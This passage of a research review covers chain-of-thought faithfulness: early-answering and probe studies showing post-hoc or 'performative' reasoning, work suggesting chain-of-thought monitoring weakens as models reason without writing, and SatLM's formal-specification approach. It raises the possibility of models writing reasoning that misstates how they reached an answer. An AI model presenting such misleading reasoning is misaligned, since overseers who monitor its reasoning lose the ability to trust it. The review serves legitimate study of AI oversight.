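The correction removes the letter preference, but it ties the score to accuracy. Consider a simplified model that always answers a share *q* of the questions correctly and picks a new option at random each time on the rest, with or without reasoning. If each question has *k* options, its accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*. Its *U* is the same number, because its answers with and without reasoning match on every question it can answer and by chance on one in *k* of the others. Its *N* is 1/*k*, because the letter stays the same after shuffling only by chance. The normalized score is therefore *k* times the accuracy. Real models differ from this one, since reasoning helps them on some questions and their guesses are not random, but *U* still tends to be higher and *N* lower when a model can answer more questions without reasoning.

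Across models and tasks, Bentham and colleagues found a linear relationship between accuracy and the normalized score, with accuracy accounting for 74% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.74). For the original measure, R² was 0.025. They conclude that the same-answer rate is a poor measure of faithfulness. If it were a good one, every model that solved a task well would have to reason differently from what it writes, however convincing the writing.

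They did reproduce part of the original pattern. In Meta's Llama 2 family, which they tested at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, larger models scored as less faithful both before and after normalization. In the Pythia family, the model with 1 billion parameters scored as most faithful on the original measure, and normalization flattened most of the curve. So 13 billion parameters is not a special size, and inverse scaling is not unique to Anthropic's models. But a normalized score that follows accuracy would rise with size in any family whose larger models are more accurate, so the Llama result does not show what the trend means.

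Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may have learned the facts in its reasoning steps during training and may use them whether or not it writes them out. Its answer would then stay the same without the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought could be an accurate account of how the model reached it.

### Answers that a model settles early

Comparing answers cannot show when a model settles on one. Several later studies have used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations.

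Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed a probe at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last point before the reasoning starts. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, every score was at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, scores ranged from 0.688 to 0.878.

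A predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. The models did not need the reasoning to answer, but they followed it when it was there. Removing the reasoning and corrupting it can therefore give opposite results for the same model and task.

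Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' activations in the direction found by the probe, which often reversed the answer. In one case, the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows from that. In others, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. These errors resemble the nonfactual and inconsistent explanations that Ye and Durrett counted in 2022. Because Cox and colleagues kept pushing the activations while the model wrote its reasoning, the experiment shows that this direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed beforehand.

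Much larger reasoning models behave similarly on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tracked each chain of thought using a probe, early answering, and a second language model that read the text and reported whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the early answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the models worked out their answers as they wrote.

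In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. It misrepresents the model's certainty, though the arguments for and against the options may be sound. Some expressions of doubt were genuine, since steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden insight were about twice as common in the other responses.

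The probes also give some support to the inverse-scaling claim. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the final answer to an MMLU question was easier to decode at the start of the reasoning in larger models. However, the smaller models are Qwen models trained on R1's output, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

A model's early preference for an answer can also shape its reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident small models were before they wrote any reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident about a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter and more likely to support its first answer, and the reasoning seldom corrected that answer when it was wrong. On AQuA, by contrast, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

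Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a mathematics problem and had them finish 50 times from that point, to estimate how likely they were to reach a given answer. In one chain of thought, two steps that both began with a question about a possible mistake looked equally important. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

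Du and colleagues also counted the responses in which the correct answer was the likely outcome at every step. Switching on the model's longer "thinking" mode raised the share of these responses from 24% to 61%, and going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised it from 25% to 39%. They conclude that more of the problems are effectively solved before the response begins. This conclusion is too strong, because each of the 50 completions includes the rest of the reasoning. A high chance at the start may only mean that the model can reliably work out the answer in writing. They note themselves that a step in evaluating a logical expression can be necessary and still have no measured effect, if the model would always have written an equivalent one.

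### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Developers now directly track how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability.

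This offers a simpler explanation of the 2023 scaling result. As pretraining improves, models can answer more questions without written reasoning, so their answers on a fixed set of tasks depend on it less. On tasks that are still too hard to do without it, the dependence can remain, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond. In this account, a model's size matters only relative to the difficulty of the task, which fits the results on addition better than a rule that large models are unfaithful.

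This is still a problem for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, since harmful plans may be no harder to form than exam answers. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. They regard both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

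In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (December 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning ability are strongly correlated. The post also points to looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so compute more without writing more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. draganover wants every leading developer to publish its models' perplexities alongside the length of the tasks they can complete without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done.

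## How later work used the 2022 findings, and which of them held

Lanham and colleagues worked on a problem related to Ye and Durrett's but did not cite them. Later researchers cite the 2022 study, though not all for the same finding.

### What later papers cite the study for

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that developers are making explanations more convincing, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Their section on plausibility cites Ye and Durrett for the point that convincing explanations are not always factually correct. For faithfulness they turn to the tests by Turpin and Lanham, so they use each study for what it measured.

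Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, cite the study for the link between factual explanations and correct answers. They write that people rated the explanations and that the strength of the link depends on the dataset. Their summary is nearly right, but people rated factuality only on ADVHOTPOT, and the link also depended on the model and on whether the explanation came before the answer.

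*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study in its review of earlier work for the finding that explanations can lack grounding in the input, which is a problem of factuality. Its introduction lists the study with later hint tests as research on faithfulness, or whether a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its decision. Ye and Durrett raised that issue in their closing caveats, but the inconsistent explanations were their only measurement of it.

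The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ye and Durrett's 2022 study, along with two other papers, for the claim that the relevance and order of the examples in a prompt matter more than their meaning, so that models can reach correct answers even from invalid reasons. The 2022 study offers little support for this. In its most relevant experiment, using the prompt examples most similar to each question, without explanations, raised InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI only from 56.8% to 58.9%. The survey's section on faithfulness relies on other papers.

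### Do explanations make answers more accurate?

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues cite Ye and Durrett for the finding that a chain of thought sometimes lowers accuracy, and test whether self-consistency makes up the loss. With this method, the model writes several chains of thought for the same question, and the most common answer is used as the final one. The table gives the accuracy of PaLM 540B in percent.

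| Task | No reasoning | One chain of thought | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| E-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| HotpotQA (exact match) | 27.1 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

In the first five rows, the model had to judge whether one statement follows from another. HotpotQA is the source of ADVHOTPOT, but in this table the model had to answer its questions from memory, without the paragraphs.

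A single chain of thought lowered accuracy on three of the seven tasks. Accuracy on E-SNLI fell by 4.8 points, so the loss that Ye and Durrett saw in InstructGPT reappeared, in a milder form, in a much more accurate model. Self-consistency more than recovered the loss, but the comparison is uneven because it compares a vote over several responses with a single response. The vote also ignores the content of the explanations, so an answer can win even if every explanation behind it misstates the premise.

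The broadest test of the accuracy finding is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which Ye and Durrett co-wrote but which does not cite their 2022 study. The team searched the 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in all. They left out methods such as self-consistency because these use more computation. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without.

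Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets, without solved examples in the prompt. Adding examples made little difference to which tasks benefited from chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
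| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even on MMLU, an exam benchmark of knowledge questions, the gain from chain-of-thought came largely from mathematics. As much as 95% of it came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

Soft reasoning, which covers questions in everyday language that require more than a simple inference, is the category closest to Ye and Durrett's tasks. It includes MuSiQue, whose questions, like ADVHOTPOT's, require combining several facts. The published MuSiQue scores for the 14 models average 63.5% for direct answers and 62.4% with a chain of thought.

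The average gain of two points on soft reasoning varied between models. GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 74.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.6% to 75.7%, while the small Qwen 2 7B fell from 54.4% to 49.4%. The most capable model also gained the most in 2022. Part of Claude's gain came from puzzles about allocating people to a team's tasks, where it rose from 63.2% to 80.4%, but it lost 3.5 points on MuSiQue. The small gains of 2022 were therefore partly due to weak models, though stronger models still did not improve on every textual task.

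To find out why mathematics and logic benefit from chain-of-thought, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, such as a short program. The models then either gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to software that ran it. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, and using the software was better still in most settings. This supports Ye and Durrett's 2022 suggestion that the large gains in earlier work came from tasks that resemble running a program. It may also explain why text-davinci-002 gained 15 points on SYNTH, since its passages are generated from templates and are easy to translate into logic.

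*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) comes close to repeating the 2022 experiment on E-SNLI. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024 using prompts with six solved examples. Average accuracy was 72.4% without explanations, 72.6% with explanations written by people, and 71.1% with explanations each model wrote itself. With explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, average accuracy fell to 60.8%.

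Results differed on other tasks in the same study. When models had to pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair, explanations from o3-mini raised accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4%, but the models' own explanations lowered it to 55.6%. Sarcasm is neither mathematics nor formal logic, so the rule from Sprague and colleagues has exceptions.

Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled the explanations so that each accompanied the wrong example. On E-SNLI, shuffled human-written explanations were 10.6 points less useful than matched ones. An explanation's meaning therefore matters more, at least on this task, than the summary by Pan and colleagues suggests.

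In a further experiment, Dhaini and colleagues scored the models' own explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. On E-SNLI, this added 0.2 points with one measure and 0.5 with the other. Across the study, the two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, so the result is weak evidence on whether faithful explanations make better examples.

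The finding that gains on textual tasks are small has therefore held up fairly well for prompting. None of these experiments included the reasoning models that became common from late 2024. Sprague and colleagues recommended moving beyond prompts to models trained more heavily to reason.

### Does a false explanation still signal a wrong answer?

No one appears to have directly rerun Ye and Durrett's factuality and calibration tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Their own data do show how the reliability of explanations changes as a model improves.

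Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. It writes a nonfactual explanation for a share *s* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The chance that an answer with a nonfactual explanation is wrong is then

(1 − a)s / ((1 − a)s + af).

The published rates imply that when InstructGPT answered before explaining on SYNTH, its accuracy was 55%, and its explanations were nonfactual for 92% of wrong answers and 12% of correct ones. An answer with a nonfactual explanation therefore had an 86% chance of being wrong. If accuracy rose to 95% and the other two rates stayed the same, that chance would drop to 28%, and most nonfactual explanations would accompany correct answers.

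This did not happen for text-davinci-002, because *f* fell as well. The model answered 204 of 250 questions correctly. Of its 42 nonfactual explanations, roughly 39 accompanied wrong answers and about 3 accompanied correct ones. A nonfactual explanation was at least as reliable a sign of a wrong answer as before, but the model made fewer mistakes. Judging answers by factuality beat always guessing "right" by 14.2 points, compared with 34.8 points for InstructGPT.

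If a model is right 98% of the time, the margin cannot exceed 2 points, however good the warning is. Someone using the model where mistakes have serious consequences might still want to catch half of the remaining errors.

Much depends on whether *f* stays low outside SYNTH. The people in SYNTH are invented, so a model can get information about who hangs out with a student only from the passage. With real documents, a model may get the right answer from its training and then generate a nonfactual explanation for it.

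Xu and colleagues found signs of this in a small model, Qwen3-4B, answering questions about scientific papers. They trained it by on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes responses and a larger "teacher" model supplies the training signal. Training raised the student's accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4%, but the share of its relevant claims supported by the source paper fell from 69.8% to 57.0%, according to an automatic evaluator. Experts who checked a separate set of responses also found more unsupported claims after training, with the error rate rising from 28.5% to 38.3%.

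The researchers then edited one critical fact in each paper so that the text supported a different answer. When the student had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept the old answer 20.1% of the time before training and 35.8% afterwards. The increase was about 5 percentage points where the student had a weak preference for the original answer before reading the paper, and about 20 where the preference was strongest. This is consistent with the student relying on prior knowledge.

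In 2022 the more accurate models had also tended to write more factual explanations, but here accuracy and factuality did not rise together. This result still does not test the warning, because Xu and colleagues did not report whether unsupported claims came more often with wrong answers than with right ones, which is what *s* and *f* measure. The decline is not inevitable. When the teacher was told which passage contained the answer, the student's accuracy reached 60.6% and its share of supported claims reached 76.0%.

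Kunz and Kuhlmann found a more favourable result with a stronger model, GPT-4. Three people read its responses to 200 instructions. At least two of them agreed that 137 responses contained an explanation, and no two judged the same explanation misleading. But these were everyday instructions, many of them requests for facts or lists, rather than questions chosen to be difficult, so GPT-4 may have had few wrong answers to justify.

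### Ye's later work on explanations

Ye's *Research Statement* describes two uses for explanations. One is to check an answer after the model gives it, as the 2022 calibrators did. The other is to put explanations in the prompt to show the model how to reason, which is the subject of much of Ye's work after 2022. Ye argues that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the explanations, and that subtle differences between them can change accuracy widely.

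In *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Ye and Durrett automated the choice of which explanations to put in a prompt. For each example in the prompt, they had the model write several candidate explanations, using the other examples as a guide. They then searched for the combination of candidates that scored best on a set of questions with automatically produced answers. The chosen explanations worked better than those written by crowdworkers. In a related 2023 paper, Ye and colleagues selected examples that are relevant to the question but show different reasoning skills.

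These methods choose explanations by the accuracy they produce. They do not check whether the model's explanation for a new question is factual or faithful, so a prompt could raise accuracy without improving either.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes further by changing how the answer is produced. It divides problem solving into three steps: parsing the text into a precise statement of the problem, planning a route to the answer, and executing the plan. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the language model does all three. In earlier program-aided methods, the model parses and plans by writing a program, which an interpreter executes. In SatLM, the model only parses the problem into a formal specification, and an automated theorem prover plans and executes the solution.

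For example, the specification might contain the constraints x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, with x − 2 as the quantity to find. The prover works out that x is 2 and y is 1, and returns 0. In general, it looks for a value *a* that satisfies

∀V (Φ̂ ⇒ Q̂ = a),

where *Φ̂* is the set of constraints that the model wrote, *Q̂* is the quantity to find and *V* is the set of variables. In words, the answer must be *a* in every case that the constraints allow.

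With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, SatLM raised accuracy from 80.1% with a chain of thought to 99.7% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, and from 23.5% to 35.0% on law-school admission questions. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, it scored 71.8%, slightly below the 72.7% of a program-aided method, since the text of such problems often suggests the steps.

The prover derives the answer only from the written specification, so to that extent the stated reasoning is faithful by construction. This rules out inconsistent explanations like the one in which InstructGPT gave the right birth dates and then named the younger man, because the prover would compare the dates itself. The prover can also produce a proof showing how the answer follows.

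Nothing checks the parsing step, so Ye and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only if the specification matches the problem. In the Tiffany example, the model might swap Nicholas's and Richard's professions, so that Tiffany seems to call a governor. The prover would then correctly derive the wrong answer, Tiffany. Like the nonfactual but consistent explanations in the 2022 study, the specification would misstate the problem but still support the answer.

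The prover can catch some parsing mistakes. For example, if the model made Nicholas a governor but left Richard as one too, both Tiffany and Matthew would fit the question. The prover detects this kind of ambiguity, as well as contradictory constraints, and the system can then decline to answer. Ye and colleagues found that declining in these cases made the remaining answers more accurate. The check plays a similar role to the 2022 calibrator on ADVHOTPOT, but it examines only the specification itself, whereas the calibrator compared the explanation with the passage.

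The prover also doesn't show why the model wrote the specification it did. A model could choose an answer first and then write constraints that lead to it. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this problem about systems that select their own evidence. The specification also contains plain-English comments that help the model translate the problem. The prover doesn't check these comments, so someone who reads only them is trusting an unverified explanation.

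SatLM also needs a problem that can be stated formally. Ye gives the example of a legal case in which the conditions for guilt are strict, but whether the suspect meets them is debatable. For such cases, Ye proposes combining formal constraints with statements in ordinary language, which would bring back some reasoning that a prover cannot verify.
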